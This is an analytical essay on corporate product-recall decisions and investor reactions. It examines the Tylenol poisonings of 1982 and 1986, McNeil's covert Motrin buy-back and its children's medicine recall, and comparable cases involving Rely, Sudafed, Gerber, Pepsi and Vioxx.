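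The share price on the day of the nationwide withdrawal could have come closest to showing N. If the withdrawal had been a complete surprise and the only news that day, the change in the company's value would have been investors' estimate of N − W. But it came on 5 October, a day after the strychnine poisoning in California, and a price change could have been a response to either. The withdrawal was also not much of a surprise after five days of government warnings and emptying shelves. If investors already thought it 80% likely, only a fifth of its effect was left to appear in the price. A withdrawal worth $200 million to shareholders would then have raised the shares by 0.5% on the day, too little to notice. Even a clear reaction would have shown only investors' guess about what would happen if the capsules stayed on sale.

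### Whether investors reward early recalls

Researchers can compare companies that recalled products early with companies that waited, though they cannot test what would have happened if Johnson & Johnson had waited in 1982. Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009), in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect its Financial Value?*, found that share prices fell more after proactive recalls, in which a company acts early and on its own initiative, than after passive ones. They attributed the difference to investors taking a prompt recall as a sign that the company expects heavy losses.

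This result is awkward for the argument that Tylenol shows prompt action pays, but it has two weaknesses as a guide to the case. Companies may be quicker to recall their most dangerous products, in which case investors are reacting to the danger and not to the speed. And a recall can only act as a signal if it gives investors new information. In most recalls the company knows far more about the defect than outsiders do, but by 5 October 1982 the deaths had been front-page news for days, and Johnson and Johnson knew little that the public did not.

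Later research has not settled the matter. In *Product Recall*, a review of marketing research, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) report that most studies find a fall in the share price on average. The falls range from 0.24% to 17.36%, with the largest in a study of Firestone tyres and the Ford Explorer. Some studies find no significant effect, and one study of food recalls found a gain of 6.06%. They list the best time to recall as an open question. Using FDA records, they calculated that companies took an average of 61 days to recall a product after learning of a possible defect, and in one case 895 days. They also note that marketing researchers know little about drug recalls, since most of the evidence concerns cars, food and consumer goods.

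The largest recent test, *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022), analysed 3,117 car recalls over 48 years and found that 73% came in clusters. One company announced a recall after a quiet period of about 16 days, and on average 7.6 more recalls followed over the next month or so. The first company's stock-market penalty was up to 67% larger than that of the companies that followed. If a follower lost 0.3% of its value, for example, the leader could lose 0.5%. The penalty for leading grew with the time since the last cluster, and the advantage of following shrank as the days passed.

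A car maker with a known defect therefore has a reason to wait for another company to announce a defect first. Roddel (2021), in a University of Notre Dame announcement of the study, describes the result as unnecessary delay, whether or not the companies intend it. Johnson and Johnson had no other company to follow, because only its product had killed anyone. Waiting would not have spared it the penalty for going first.

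Shareholders seem to fare worse when a company waits for the government before recalling a product than when it waits for a competitor. Astvansh and colleagues summarise a 2023 study by Astvansh and Eshghi of 612 vehicle recalls between 2009 and 2019. The average abnormal return from two days before the announcement through the day itself was −0.22%, and it was worse when a long regulatory investigation had come first. Investors may dislike the delay itself, or long investigations may involve more serious defects.

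Sikdar (2024), in *From Product Recalls to Recovery*, combined earlier studies from several countries in a meta-analysis and found that share prices typically fell after voluntary recalls, though by less in countries where people are more averse to uncertainty. This is evidence against the idea that investors generally reward voluntary recalls. But these falls, like the fall in Johnson and Johnson's shares, reflect both the defect and the recall, so they don't isolate the effect of the recall.

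### Customers and the longer term

Customers seem to react differently from investors. In *Recall Campaign Timing*, the most recent of these tests, Kumar, Steven and Guntuka (2025) examined sales and share prices after American car recalls between 2010 and 2015. Companies that were first in their part of the industry to recall had an advantage in sales. Recalling after a competitor also helped a company's performance, but less so the longer the company waited. Companies did worse when they took a long time between reporting a defect and telling owners that a repair was available.

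Investors probably treat a recall announcement mainly as news about costs, and the share price adjusts within days. Customers deciding what to buy next year may care more about how the company behaved and whether it fixed the problem. If so, a study with a three-day window will miss much of the benefit of acting early, unless investors are good at predicting what customers will do.

Liu, Shankar and Yun (2017), in *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls*, measured both the immediate reaction and the long-term returns of car companies' shares after 280 recalls between 2005 and 2015. According to a summary by the Marketing Science Institute, *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, companies did best in the long term when they started the recall voluntarily, tried to put things right afterwards and showed commitment to the brand, all of which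 Johnson and Johnson did. This evidence is weaker than evidence from short-term returns, because many other things affect a share price over months or years, and well-run companies may be both quicker to recall and more profitable for other reasons.

The clearest commercial reason to delay a recall is the hope that nobody will discover the defect. In Bromiley and Marcus's model, a company deciding whether to sell a defective product compares the profit from selling it with the loss if the defect is discovered, multiplied by the chance of discovery. They applied the model to a recall of 1.5 million vehicles and concluded that fear of a falling share price would not deter a company unless it thought a recall very likely. *Before It's Too Late*, a more recent study that combines a mathematical model with data on cars, found that a profit-maximising manufacturer will consider delaying a recall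 when it notices the defect early and when media coverage would do more harm to sales. Such a company delays because the recall itself would bring the bad publicity, whereas in the Tylenol case the publicity came before the withdrawal.

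## Johnson and Johnson tested again, 1986 to 2010

If a lasting company culture led Johnson and Johnson to withdraw Tylenol in 1982, the company should have responded in much the same way when its products later turned out to be dangerous or faulty. In 1986, while Burke was still chairman, someone poisoned Tylenol again. Between 2008 and 2010, under William Weldon, the company had to deal with manufacturing faults in McNeil's medicines.

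### The poisoning in Yonkers

On 4 February 1986 Harriet Notarnicola bought a box of Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules at an A&P supermarket in Bronxville, just north of New York City. Three nights later her son Michael opened it to get two capsules for his girlfriend, Diane Elsroth, who was 23 and had a headache. She died in the Notarnicolas' house in nearby Yonkers. Michael testified that the box had been glued shut and that both inner seals were unbroken, according to the federal court's ruling in a lawsuit by Elsroth's estate, *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (Goettel, 1988).

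The first autopsy did not find the cause of death. A toxicologist noticed the smell of bitter almonds during further tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyanide-Laced Tylenol Kills Woman in N.Y*. The authorities announced the poisoning on Monday 10 February, and the company learned of it the same day.

Others acted before the company did. That Monday A&P ordered Tylenol capsules off the shelves of more than 1,000 supermarkets. Westchester County, which includes Yonkers and Bronxville, banned the sale of Extra-Strength capsules, and Governor Mario Cuomo urged everyone in New York State to stop taking Tylenol capsules. The FDA was more restrained than in 1982. It advised people around Yonkers to avoid Tylenol and warned the rest of the country only about one lot. It said such cases had "invariably proved local in nature". McNeil said it had no reason to think this was more than an isolated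 incident.

The Christian Science Monitor reported that the company alerted the large chains and cancelled Tylenol's advertising, and that Burke held a press conference within a day. But the company did not yet ask shops nationwide to stop selling capsules.

This was a reasonable response to what the company knew. Police were treating the death as an isolated murder. The bottle had spent three days in a private house, so the poisoner might have been someone with access to the kitchen. In that case, clearing shops in California would have achieved nothing. The lot had been on sale along the East Coast since August without another incident, and the poisoned capsules in 1982 had also turned up only in one area, around Chicago. The company also had commercial reasons to hope that the problem was local, since another national withdrawal would be expensive and would suggest that the new packaging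 had failed.

On Thursday 13 February investigators found a second poisoned bottle, in a Woolworth's a few blocks from the A&P. It came from a different lot, made at a different place and time. A murder aimed at one person now looked much less likely. The company recalled Tylenol capsules from Westchester County, where a mandate had stopped sales of Extra-Strength capsules three days earlier.

On Friday, Johnson and Johnson asked for a nationwide halt to capsule sales. According to the Pink Sheet, it told the trade to hold the stock for the time being rather than return it, although Burke said the company would accept any capsules that shops sent back. The company had therefore withdrawn the capsules without a full recall, and could have reversed the decision cheaply. Ten states also banned Extra-Strength capsules.

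The company took four days from the first news to a national halt, compared with five in 1982. Both times it began locally and widened its response after a new discovery. The second bottle mattered because it suggested that a stranger could get poisoned capsules into shops despite the new packaging. It did not show that the danger had spread, and the FDA found no more cyanide when it examined almost 500,000 capsules from across the country.

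### The end of capsules

On Monday 17 February Burke announced that Johnson and Johnson would stop selling nonprescription drugs in capsules. The decision covered two smaller brands as well as Tylenol. It ended sales of Tylenol capsules in the United States and 14 other countries, according to The Press's *Pain-killer sales stopped* (1986). Burke said the company could not control tampering after capsules left its plant and so owed it to consumers to remove them.

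Unlike in 1982, Johnson and Johnson had no better package to promise in 1986. Goettel found that McNeil's own research had shown that a determined, skilled person could get into the triple-sealed package without leaving a trace an ordinary buyer would see. One McNeil official called such people "the Rembrandt kind of criminals". Other drug makers were trying to seal each capsule. Eli Lilly put a band of gelatin around the join, and Sterling Drug welded its Panadol capsules with sound waves. Johnson and Johnson told TIME that it had studied such methods and considered none of them completely secure.

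So the company had known about the weakness before Elsroth died. Burke said that after 1982 it had chosen to triple-seal the bottles, wait for a way to seal the capsules, and gradually move customers to caplets. That plan was defensible if another poisoning was unlikely, but it left customers with a known risk while the company kept earning money from capsules. TIME reported that Elsroth's mother said the decision to stop selling capsules came "three years too late".

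The law did not require the company to stop. Goettel ruled that a drug maker has no duty to design its products to defeat criminal tampering, and pointed out that the FDA had considered the danger of capsules in 1982 and allowed them. He dismissed all the estate's claims, including one for $92 million in punitive damages. But he did not rule until November 1988, and in February 1986 the company could not be sure how a court would treat it, especially if it resumed selling capsules and someone else died.

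Giving up capsules was also easier than it would have been in 1982. Capsules now made up about 30% of Tylenol's sales, or about $158 million a year. Caplets, which had not existed in 1982, already made up 15% and gave people who disliked tablets something smooth and easy to swallow. The company could expect to lose many capsule customers whatever it did. The Los Angeles Times reported that, according to Burke, surveys that week had found a "sizable number" of people who did not know whether they would ever use the capsules again. Goettel later described the end of capsules as an effort to bolster consumer confidence.

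So the company went further in 1986 largely because its earlier remedy had failed and it had a substitute ready. Conscience may have contributed, but the commercial case was good. Most other drug makers, whose capsules had not been poisoned that February, said they would keep selling them. Bristol-Myers discontinued its nonprescription capsules in June, after someone put cyanide in its Excedrin, according to Citeline's *Bristol-Myers Discontinuing OTC Capsule Business with Plans to Introduce New Caplet Dosages*.

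TIME put the cost to Johnson and Johnson at up to $150 million. The company later reported $85 million after tax, compared with about $50 million in 1982. The Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Scare Cited as J&J Reports Loss* linked this charge to a quarterly loss, but one-time charges totaled $335 million, and the other $250 million alone exceeded the $171 million the company had earned in the same quarter a year before. The board was confident enough to raise the dividend.

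Investors were calm too. Johnson and Johnson's shares fell 5¾ points in the week after the poisoning and rose 1½ in the week of the announcement. Tylenol survived again, and in 1988 Goettel cited its "prodigious sales", though he gave no figures. By then the company was selling gelcaps, caplets with a thin gelatin coat that makes them look like capsules.

Burke wanted people to hear about the decision. Citeline noted that he announced it on Washington's birthday, a slow news day, which ensured heavy coverage. He had also announced the return of capsules in 1982 on a holiday, Veterans Day.

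### The quiet purchase of Motrin

Twenty-three years later, McNeil's managers were trying to avoid publicity. In November 2008 the company told the FDA that some of its Motrin, a brand of the painkiller ibuprofen, was dissolving too slowly. The fault affected two lots of eight-caplet vials, which sold mainly in petrol stations and convenience stores. 6abc's *Congress investigating J&J 'phantom recall'* (2010) puts the total at more than 88,000 packets. The caplets might be slow to relieve pain, but they were not poisonous.

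McNeil stopped distributing the caplets but did not announce a recall. Two hearings held by the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (2011) in May and September 2010 covered what it did next. On 23 March 2009 McNeil told the FDA that it had hired a contractor to check how many caplets were still in shops. On 1 April it instructed the contractor to buy them all and tell shop staff nothing about it. ABC News reported that workers were warned in a document headed "Motrin Purchase Project" to act like ordinary customers and not to mention a recall. By 16 April they had visited 250 shops, and on 21 April McNeil told the FDA that it was retrieving the caplets.

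*Johnson & Johnson's Recall of Children's Tylenol and Other Children's Medicines* (2011), the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's record of the second hearing, includes e-mails that leave little doubt that McNeil wanted to avoid the expense and publicity of a recall. One McNeil executive wrote, "We are just trying to prevent a recall and a lot of expended dollars." Another described an agreement with the FDA to carry out a "soft market withdrawal" instead of a recall as "a major win for us, as it limits the press". When the estimated cost doubled to about $400,000, McNeil's president, Peter Luther, complained about the expense and told his staff to get it done as soon as possible. Another message suggested telling customers who asked for the vials that McNeil no longer made them, which was true but would not have prompted anyone to check the bottle at home.

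Colleen Goggins, who ran Johnson and Johnson's consumer business, estimated that the scheme recovered about 1% of what the company had shipped. If that is right, and the purchases cost $400,000, McNeil paid roughly $450 for each packet of eight pills.

The Nevada Appeal reported that the FDA learned of the secrecy through a contractor's slip, but Joshua Sharfstein, the agency's principal deputy commissioner, believed a state pharmacy board had alerted it. In July 2009 the FDA told McNeil to register the removal as a recall. The recall followed in early August, more than eight months after the company had reported the fault.

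The agency was partly to blame for the delay. E-mails between McNeil employees, which ABC News obtained, suggest that the FDA's director in San Juan, Puerto Rico, had agreed to let McNeil keep collecting the caplets without a national recall. Sharfstein said he had seen no sign that the FDA knew the contractors were posing as customers, but he admitted that it should have asked questions sooner. He also thought none of this would have happened if the FDA had been able to order a recall.

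In May 2010 Goggins told the committee that the company had never intended to hide anything and that she knew nothing about the instructions. By September she had seen them, and said McNeil should have been more straightforward with shops. Perrone (2010), an Associated Press reporter, quoted Weldon as saying the company had "made a mistake". Weldon said the caplets posed no safety risk and that buying them was a quick way to remove a small quantity. He also said McNeil had written to its retail customers in May 2009 that it was removing the product. That letter weakens the charge of complete secrecy, but McNeil sent it at least a month after the covert purchases began.

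### The recall of children's medicines

A much larger failure occurred at Fort Washington, the plant from which Collins had managed the response in 1982. Around 1 May 2009, a customer complained of black specks in a bottle of Infants' Tylenol, and the specks were found to contain nickel and chromium. According to the Department of Justice's *McNeil-PPC Inc. Pleads Guilty in Connection with Adulterated Infants' and Children's Over-the-Counter*, McNeil found metal particles in many other bottles but never completed a plan to correct the problem. When FDA inspectors asked for a list of affected batches in 2010, the list included 30.

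McNeil had been slow with other complaints too. In 2008 customers reported a musty smell in products from its plant in Puerto Rico, and some had nausea or vomiting. The company should have told the FDA within three days, but it took about a year to investigate properly. The smell came from a chemical in treated wooden pallets. In January 2010 the FDA sent a warning letter that criticised senior management at Johnson and Johnson as well as McNeil. The next month it summoned executives from both companies to discuss whether McNeil's corporate culture supported good quality control. Sharfstein called the meeting extraordinary because the agency usually discussed particular faults and had now taken its concerns to McNeil's parent company.

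The FDA returned to Fort Washington in April, sooner than usual because of the plant's record. McNeil had stopped production a few days earlier because of the particles, and on 30 April it recalled over 136 million bottles of liquid medicine for infants and children. FDA scientists judged the risk remote. The agency examined more than 2,400 reports of illness and other adverse events and could not link any serious injury or death directly to the recalled products.

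Weldon cited the breadth of this recall as evidence that the company put patients first. The company did recall every children's liquid from the plant, keep the plant closed and lose the sales. Sharfstein said the company had carried out the recall vigorously, and agreed that without its cooperation the bottles would probably still have been on sale. But the company acted under heavy regulatory pressure, a year after the first complaint about specks. It had already received a public warning and a reprimand in person, and inspectors were in the factory.

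Goggins attributed the failures to people, leadership and processes, and said the company had replaced six senior managers. Luther was not one of them. Weldon denied that cost-cutting was responsible and said McNeil's spending on quality had been flat or rising between 2006 and 2009. He said the smell had been very hard to trace scientifically, but admitted that the company should have found the cause in 2008.

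In March 2015 McNeil pleaded guilty to selling adulterated medicine and agreed to pay $25 million, a quarter of the cost of the 1982 recall before adjusting for inflation. *Maker of kids' Tylenol pleads guilty over metal particles* (Rubinkam and Dale, 2015) reported that prosecutors said McNeil had known about the problem for nearly a year. The offence was a misdemeanour, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *McNeil-PPC Inc. Pleads Guilty In Connection With Adulterated Infants' And Children's Liquid*. "Adulterated" here meant that McNeil had broken manufacturing rules, and prosecutors did not have to prove that any bottle was harmful.

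### Whether culture explains 1982

| | Tylenol, 1982 | Tylenol, 1986 | Motrin, 2008–09 | Children's medicines, 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Outside poisoner | Outside poisoner | Company's fault | Company's fault |
| Known harm | Seven deaths | One death | No known injuries | No serious injury traced to the faults |
| Public knowledge before the company acted nationally | Front-page news | Widespread news | Almost none | Little about the metal particles |
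| Chairman | Burke | Burke | Weldon | Weldon |
| Time from knowledge to national withdrawal or public recall | 5 days | 4 days | About 8 months | About 12 months |

The company acted within days when strangers had poisoned its product and the resulting deaths were widely known, but took months when it was at fault itself and few people knew. Which of these conditions mattered most cannot be determined from four cases, because they all changed together.

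The severity of the danger explains some of the difference. A company that cares about its customers can reasonably respond faster to cyanide than to a slow painkiller. But a low risk does not explain why McNeil told contractors to conceal what they were doing. McNeil also could not be sure the musty smell was harmless while its cause was unknown.

Publicity probably mattered more. In 1982 and 1986 reporters and public officials knew about the deaths at least as soon as the company did, so it could not keep quiet. With Motrin it could, and its managers were pleased to do so. Judge Barry had argued in 1986 that a company that knowingly let harm continue would almost certainly be found out. McNeil was found out, but only after months and partly by luck.

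It also mattered who was to blame. Burke could call the poisonings terrorism and present the company as a fellow victim, and most customers agreed. A company that recalls a product for bad manufacturing admits its own failure and can face inspectors and lawsuits.

The effect of leadership is harder to separate from that of publicity. Burke personally took charge of the response to both poisonings, while McNeil's managers ran the Motrin purchases and Goggins said she had not known of them. Congressman Dennis Kucinich told her this was hard to believe. If she was right, the parent company's values had little chance to influence the decision. Johnson and Johnson had always left its subsidiaries to run themselves, and a chairman is much more likely to step in when a problem is on the evening news. Burke might never have heard of the Motrin scheme, though he might have stopped it if he had.

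Another possibility is that the culture was real in 1982 and later decayed. At the September hearing, Representative Elijah Cummings cited a Fortune article which suggested that McNeil's quality control had been exceptional until 2002, the year Weldon took over. Weldon denied that cost-cutting had caused the problems. But even if the article was right, a culture that one change of leadership could undo was not a lasting one. The 1986 decision is weak evidence of a lasting culture, because the same chairman still led the company and knew how well the first withdrawal had turned out.

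The evidence supports the narrower claim that Johnson and Johnson under Burke responded well to public emergencies. Its reputation was a poor guide to how it would handle a hidden fault. According to Auburn University, Barron's ranked it second among the world's most respected companies in 2010, the year of the children's medicine recall, in a survey that considered ethical business practices.

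## What other companies did with suspect products, 1980 to 2004

Johnson and Johnson's record alone cannot show how companies generally behave. Between 1980 and 2004, at least five other large American companies had to decide publicly whether to keep selling a product suspected of causing harm. Procter and Gamble, Burroughs Wellcome and Merck withdrew their products. Gerber and Pepsi kept selling theirs, and Pepsi was clearly right to do so.

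### Rely tampons, 1980

Two years before the Tylenol poisonings, Procter and Gamble gave up Rely, which had won 20% of American tampon sales, according to Time's *Tampon Tussle*. Rely tampons contained polyester and carboxymethylcellulose, a combination no other brand used. The company began test-marketing them in 1974 and had sold over half a billion by the end of 1979.

The danger was toxic shock syndrome, a sudden illness caused by a bacterial toxin, with high fever and a steep fall in blood pressure. A Colorado doctor named it in 1978 after seeing it in children. In May 1980 the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) reported a strong link with menstruation, and in June it reported a link with tampons, regardless of brand. Kohen (2001) writes in *The History of the Regulation of Menstrual Tampons* that the CDC invited the manufacturers to Atlanta that June and asked what they knew about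 tampons and bacteria, but they had no information to offer.

The evidence against Rely itself built up over the next few weeks. Judge Bright set out the dates in a federal appeals ruling, *Kehm v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company* (1983). On 8 August Procter & Gamble received a credible report that a Rely user had died of the syndrome. On 21 August it learned of a Minnesota study in which the proportion of Rely users was twice as high among patients as among other tampon users. The FDA met the company on 16 September to discuss a CDC study that also linked Rely to the syndrome. The CDC reported its results on 19 September, and the company withdrew Rely on 22 September. Patricia Kehm, whose family brought the lawsuit, had started using Rely on 2 September and died four days later.

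The two sides argued over whether the withdrawal was voluntary. The company's lawyer told the jury that it had "elected to remove this product from the market" out of concern for consumers, unlike its competitors. The family produced evidence that the FDA had first recommended the withdrawal, and that the company had asked the CDC not to name Rely in its study. Another federal court, which Kohen quotes, found that the company had acted on its own initiative before the FDA threatened to sue. These accounts are compatible, because the FDA had made its wishes clear and the company complied before the agency made any threat. On 26 September, four days after the withdrawal, the company signed a consent agreement that bound it to notify customers and retrieve the tampons.

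*Procter and Gamble and Toxic Shock Syndrome*, an undated business-school case, suggests a less generous motive. The agreement let the company withdraw Rely without declaring it unsafe, whereas a recall forced by the FDA would have produced an admission that plaintiffs could use in court. The company had also asked a panel of outside experts about the CDC's findings. They were not convinced that Rely was worse than other tampons, but they could not refute the study. Procter and Gamble therefore withdrew Rely while still disputing that it was dangerous.

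Procter & Gamble could afford to withdraw Rely, since Time reported that tampons made up less than 1% of its $10.8 billion in sales. But the withdrawal cost $75 million after tax, about 12% of the previous year's profit. About 400 lawsuits followed. The Kehm family won $300,000 but no punitive damages. Judge Bright held that the company had not been reckless, because the cause of toxic shock syndrome was so uncertain that summer.

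The illness then declined, from 812 menstrual cases in 1980 to 45 in 1989, according to CDC's *Reduced Incidence of Menstrual Toxic-Shock Syndrome*. Rely's withdrawal explains only part of the decline, because the CDC thought a principal reason was that tampons in general had become less absorbent. A study in three states had found the risk about 2.7 times as high with the most absorbent tampons as with the least. The share of tampon users who chose very absorbent ones fell from 42% in 1980 to 18% in 1983 and 1% by 1986. Rely's competitors, whose brands nobody had singled out, mostly responded with warnings and gradually changed their products.

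### Poisoned capsules after Tylenol

Burroughs Wellcome had to decide much faster in 1991. In February two people near Tacoma, Washington, died after taking Sudafed 12-Hour cold capsules, and a third fell seriously ill. On Saturday 2 March officials disclosed that they were investigating cyanide. The company recalled every package in the country, about a million, rather than beginning with one lot or one city as McNeil had in 1982. The CDC dates the recall to that Saturday, while the Roanoke Times' *Poisonings Prompt Recall of Medicine* (1991) dates it to Sunday.

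The longer delay came before anyone recognised the poisonings. One headline in the State Library of North Carolina's *N&O Index Card*, an index to the newspaper in Burroughs Wellcome's home region, reads "Events behind recall stretched over a month", and another is about doctors defending their response to the deaths. Doctors can easily miss cyanide if they are not looking for it, as the first autopsy in Yonkers had shown, and a company can hardly withdraw a product for a poisoning that nobody has recognised.

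The recall was useful as well as quick. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyanide Found in Recalled Sudafed Pill, FBI Confirms* reported that the FBI found cyanide in a capsule bought at a K mart near where the victims lived. The FDA examined 124,000 other capsules in a week. According to *Poisonings associated with cyanide in over the counter cold medication* (1993), investigators attributed another death, after the publicity, to a copycat.

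Sudafed 12-Hour was one form of one brand, and Burroughs Wellcome was better known for prescription drugs such as the HIV treatment AZT. Tablets were an obvious replacement. The company's surveys found that 85% of Sudafed customers would buy them, and in April it said the capsule would not return. It had more than 28 million capsules that had never left its control. In June a federal judge let the company sell or donate them outside the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1991). The FDA was satisfied that the tampering had happened after the medicine left the company, so these capsules were almost certainly uncontaminated. Still, customers abroad would get a form of the drug that the company had abandoned at home because of poisoning.

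Three painkiller makers made quite different choices in 1986. After the Excedrin poisonings in Washington state, Bristol-Myers recalled the brand around Seattle, then Excedrin capsules nationwide, then all its nonprescription capsules. The three steps took nine days from the second death. The company gave up little, because over 90% of customers for its main brands already used tablets, Citeline reported.

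American Home Products, the maker of Anacin-3, was less willing to act. A student in Austin, Texas, died with cyanide in his blood, and police found signs of it in a bottle of Anacin-3 in his apartment. A company spokesman said it had no plans to take the drug off sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stores Pull Anacin 3 After Cyanide Death*. Walgreen, which had sold the bottle, removed Anacin-3 capsules from all its shops anyway. American Home Products had an arguable case, since one bottle in a private home did not show that anyone had tampered with stock in shops. But if there were other poisoned bottles, someone else could have died before the company acted.

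Procter and Gamble took the opposite course with Encaprin, an aspirin capsule, recalling it after tampering threats in Chicago and Detroit. The threats turned out to be a hoax, and nobody is known to have poisoned the product. Sales collapsed and the company dropped the brand, though the threats might have ruined Encaprin even without a recall.

### Gerber and Pepsi refuse

In February 1986, while Johnson & Johnson was dealing with the Yonkers poisoning, a sheriff's deputy in Swainsboro, Georgia, found slivers of glass in two jars of Gerber baby food. The Los Angeles Times' *Glass Slivers Discovered in Gerber Baby Food Jars* reported that the sheriff told residents to stop using it. Parents elsewhere soon reported glass too, but Gerber declined to order a national recall.

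The FDA broadly supported the company. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the Georgia glass might have got there innocently, and that a few cases did not point to a widespread fault (*More Glass Reported Found in Gerber Baby Food*, 1986). The industry's scale strengthens this argument, because producers filled more than a billion jars a year. If one jar in ten million contained glass, perhaps because it had chipped in a lorry or on a shelf, parents would find about 100 a year without any failure at the factory. Once newspapers carried the story, more of those parents would report what they found, and others would search jars that contained no glass.

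Maryland's governor, Harry Hughes, banned the sale of Gerber's strained peaches on 23 February. Of the 13 states with reports of glass, only Maryland suspended sales. Gerber sued the next day for $150 million, accusing state officials of creating a "climate of fear and confusion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Baby Food Ban Stirs Suit* (1986). Hughes lifted the ban on 14 March, after federal tests suggested that the glass did not come from a manufacturing defect. Gerber then dropped the suit, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported.

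The tests only partly support Gerber's refusal. They did not rule out tampering, and at least two jars had contained glass. Before the results were in, a governor had reason to suspend one flavour for three weeks to protect babies. Gerber also had more to lose than Procter and Gamble did with Rely, since baby food was its core business. Its lawsuit could have made other officials hesitate to act. The brand did not suffer much. *Gerber Products Company*, a business-encyclopedia entry written some years later, put Gerber's share of the American market at 71%.

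In June 1993 two customers in the Seattle-Tacoma area separately reported finding a syringe in a can of Diet Pepsi. According to Mental Floss, the first man noticed something rattling the morning after the can was opened, when he looked inside the empty can for a prize message. Nobody had been hurt when the FDA (1993) advised people in several western states and territories on 13 June to inspect their cans and pour the drink into a glass before drinking it.

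By Tuesday 15 June the FDA had received at least a dozen complaints from nine states, and Pepsi said it did not plan a recall. David Kessler, the FDA commissioner, thought the complaints were unrelated and expected publicity to produce more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pepsi Plans No Recall of Drinks as Reports of Syringes Spread*. Complaints eventually came from at least 24 states. Pepsi refused a recall on the grounds that nobody had found a syringe in an unopened can, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pepsi Reels From Reports Of Product Tampering*.

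Pepsi used reasoning that the FDA had also applied to Tylenol. A company spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that some of the suspect cans had been filled six months apart. One saboteur was therefore unlikely to have tampered with them all. A shopper could not have tampered with them in the shop either, because a drinks can, unlike a 1982 Tylenol bottle, does not reseal. If the syringes had not gone in at the plant, they had probably gone in after the customer opened the can, so removing Pepsi from shops would have protected nobody.

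Evidence soon showed that the reports of syringes were false. Inspectors from the FDA and Pepsi found no syringes in the cans they opened. That week, the FDA announced the first arrest for a false report, and a supermarket camera in Colorado filmed a woman apparently putting a syringe into a can. Pepsi sent the tape to television stations, according to Holmes (1993), writing in the public-relations trade press.

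But Pepsi did not need to know that every report was a hoax, because the FDA had found a simple precaution that would protect customers even if some reports were true. Anyone who poured the drink into a glass would see a needle. No such precaution existed for cyanide in a capsule. A recall would also have rewarded the hoaxers. In 1982 the FBI had feared that a Tylenol recall would encourage the poisoner, and this worry made more sense in Pepsi's case, where the crime was a false claim that anyone could copy.

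PepsiCo also had a stronger commercial reason than Johnson and Johnson to keep its product on sale. By 5 October 1982 Johnson and Johnson had already lost most of its Tylenol sales, so a withdrawal cost relatively little more. Soft drinks brought in about a third of PepsiCo's revenue, it was summer, and most people were still buying Pepsi. The Independent's *Pepsi scare* (1993) reported that some supermarkets removed it, though Holmes wrote that no large chain did. He also found little or no early effect on sales, while Mental Floss puts the loss at $25 million. Both may be roughly right, because $25 million was small for a company of PepsiCo's size.

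### Vioxx and four years of warnings

Merck's Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis and acute pain, is the case where an early decision mattered most and was hardest to make. Merck began selling it in 1999. In 2003 it was the company's second-biggest brand, with sales of $2.5 billion, about 11% of Merck's total, according to Pharmafile's *Markets stunned as Merck withdraws blockbuster Vioxx* (2004).

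The warning about Vioxx came in 2000, when patients taking it in a trial known as VIGOR had more heart attacks and other cardiovascular problems than patients taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck's researchers argued that naproxen had protected the heart, according to a 2004 account in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors.

A trial of that design could not settle the question because it had no placebo group. If patients on Vioxx have twice as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, Vioxx may have doubled the risk or naproxen may have halved it. But the larger the ratio, the more protective naproxen would have to be to explain it. For naproxen alone to explain a ratio of four to one, it would have to prevent three out of every four heart attacks, which would make it far more effective than aspirin, a drug doctors prescribe for that purpose.

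The placebo comparison came from APPROVe, a three-year Merck trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Patients who took the drug for more than 18 months had more heart attacks and strokes than those on a placebo. According to the FDA, the independent safety board recommended stopping the trial. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004, and told pharmacists by letter that the decision was effective immediately (Merck 2004).

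In September 2004 Merck had more freedom than either Procter and Gamble in 1980 or Johnson and Johnson in 1982. The FDA had allowed Vioxx to stay on sale and merely acknowledged the withdrawal. Raymond Gilmartin, Merck's chief executive, said the company could probably have kept selling it with a new label, but that patients had alternatives and a withdrawal was "the responsible course to take". California Healthline's *Merck Withdraws Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns* reports his remarks and a 27% fall in the share price that day. Lawsuits would have made continued sales risky, but Merck still made a real sacrifice by giving up a ninth of its revenue without a request from its regulator.

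Merck's conduct in the four years before that is harder to defend. Its explanation of VIGOR was possible, and withdrawing a useful drug over an ambiguous result would also have harmed patients, some of whom could not tolerate other painkillers. But Merck could have kept selling Vioxx while telling doctors plainly that it might be causing heart attacks, and promptly run a trial designed to find out. Instead it denied for years that the risk was significant, and the answer came from a study designed for another purpose. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the resulting lawsuits.

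Merck could keep disputing the danger of Vioxx partly because the harm was hard to trace in individual patients. When two people collapse within minutes of taking a capsule, laboratory tests can connect the deaths to the product. But many arthritis patients are old, and some of them have heart attacks whatever they take. No doctor could tell which heart attacks Vioxx had caused, and the extra cases became visible only when someone compared large groups.

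### What early withdrawals had in common

| Product | Evidence of harm | Share of company sales | Regulator's position | Time to decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely, 1980 | Studies linked the brand to a sometimes fatal illness | Under 1% | FDA recommended withdrawal | 32 days from the Minnesota study, 6 from the FDA meeting | Brand ended; illness became much rarer |
| Gerber, 1986 | Glass confirmed in two jars; scattered reports | Core business | FDA saw isolated cases; Maryland banned one flavour | Refused a national recall | Tests found no apparent factory defect |
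| Sudafed, 1991 | Two deaths and one serious illness from cyanide | One form of one brand; exact share unknown | FDA and state were investigating | About a day after disclosure | Tablets replaced capsules |
| Pepsi, 1993 | No injuries; no syringe in a sealed can | Soft drinks about a third | FDA doubted the reports and advised using a glass | Refused within days | Reports were hoaxes |
| Vioxx, 2004 | Ambiguous trial in 2000, clear trial in 2004 | About 11% | FDA had left it on sale | About four years from the first trial, soon after the second | Drug ended; large settlements |

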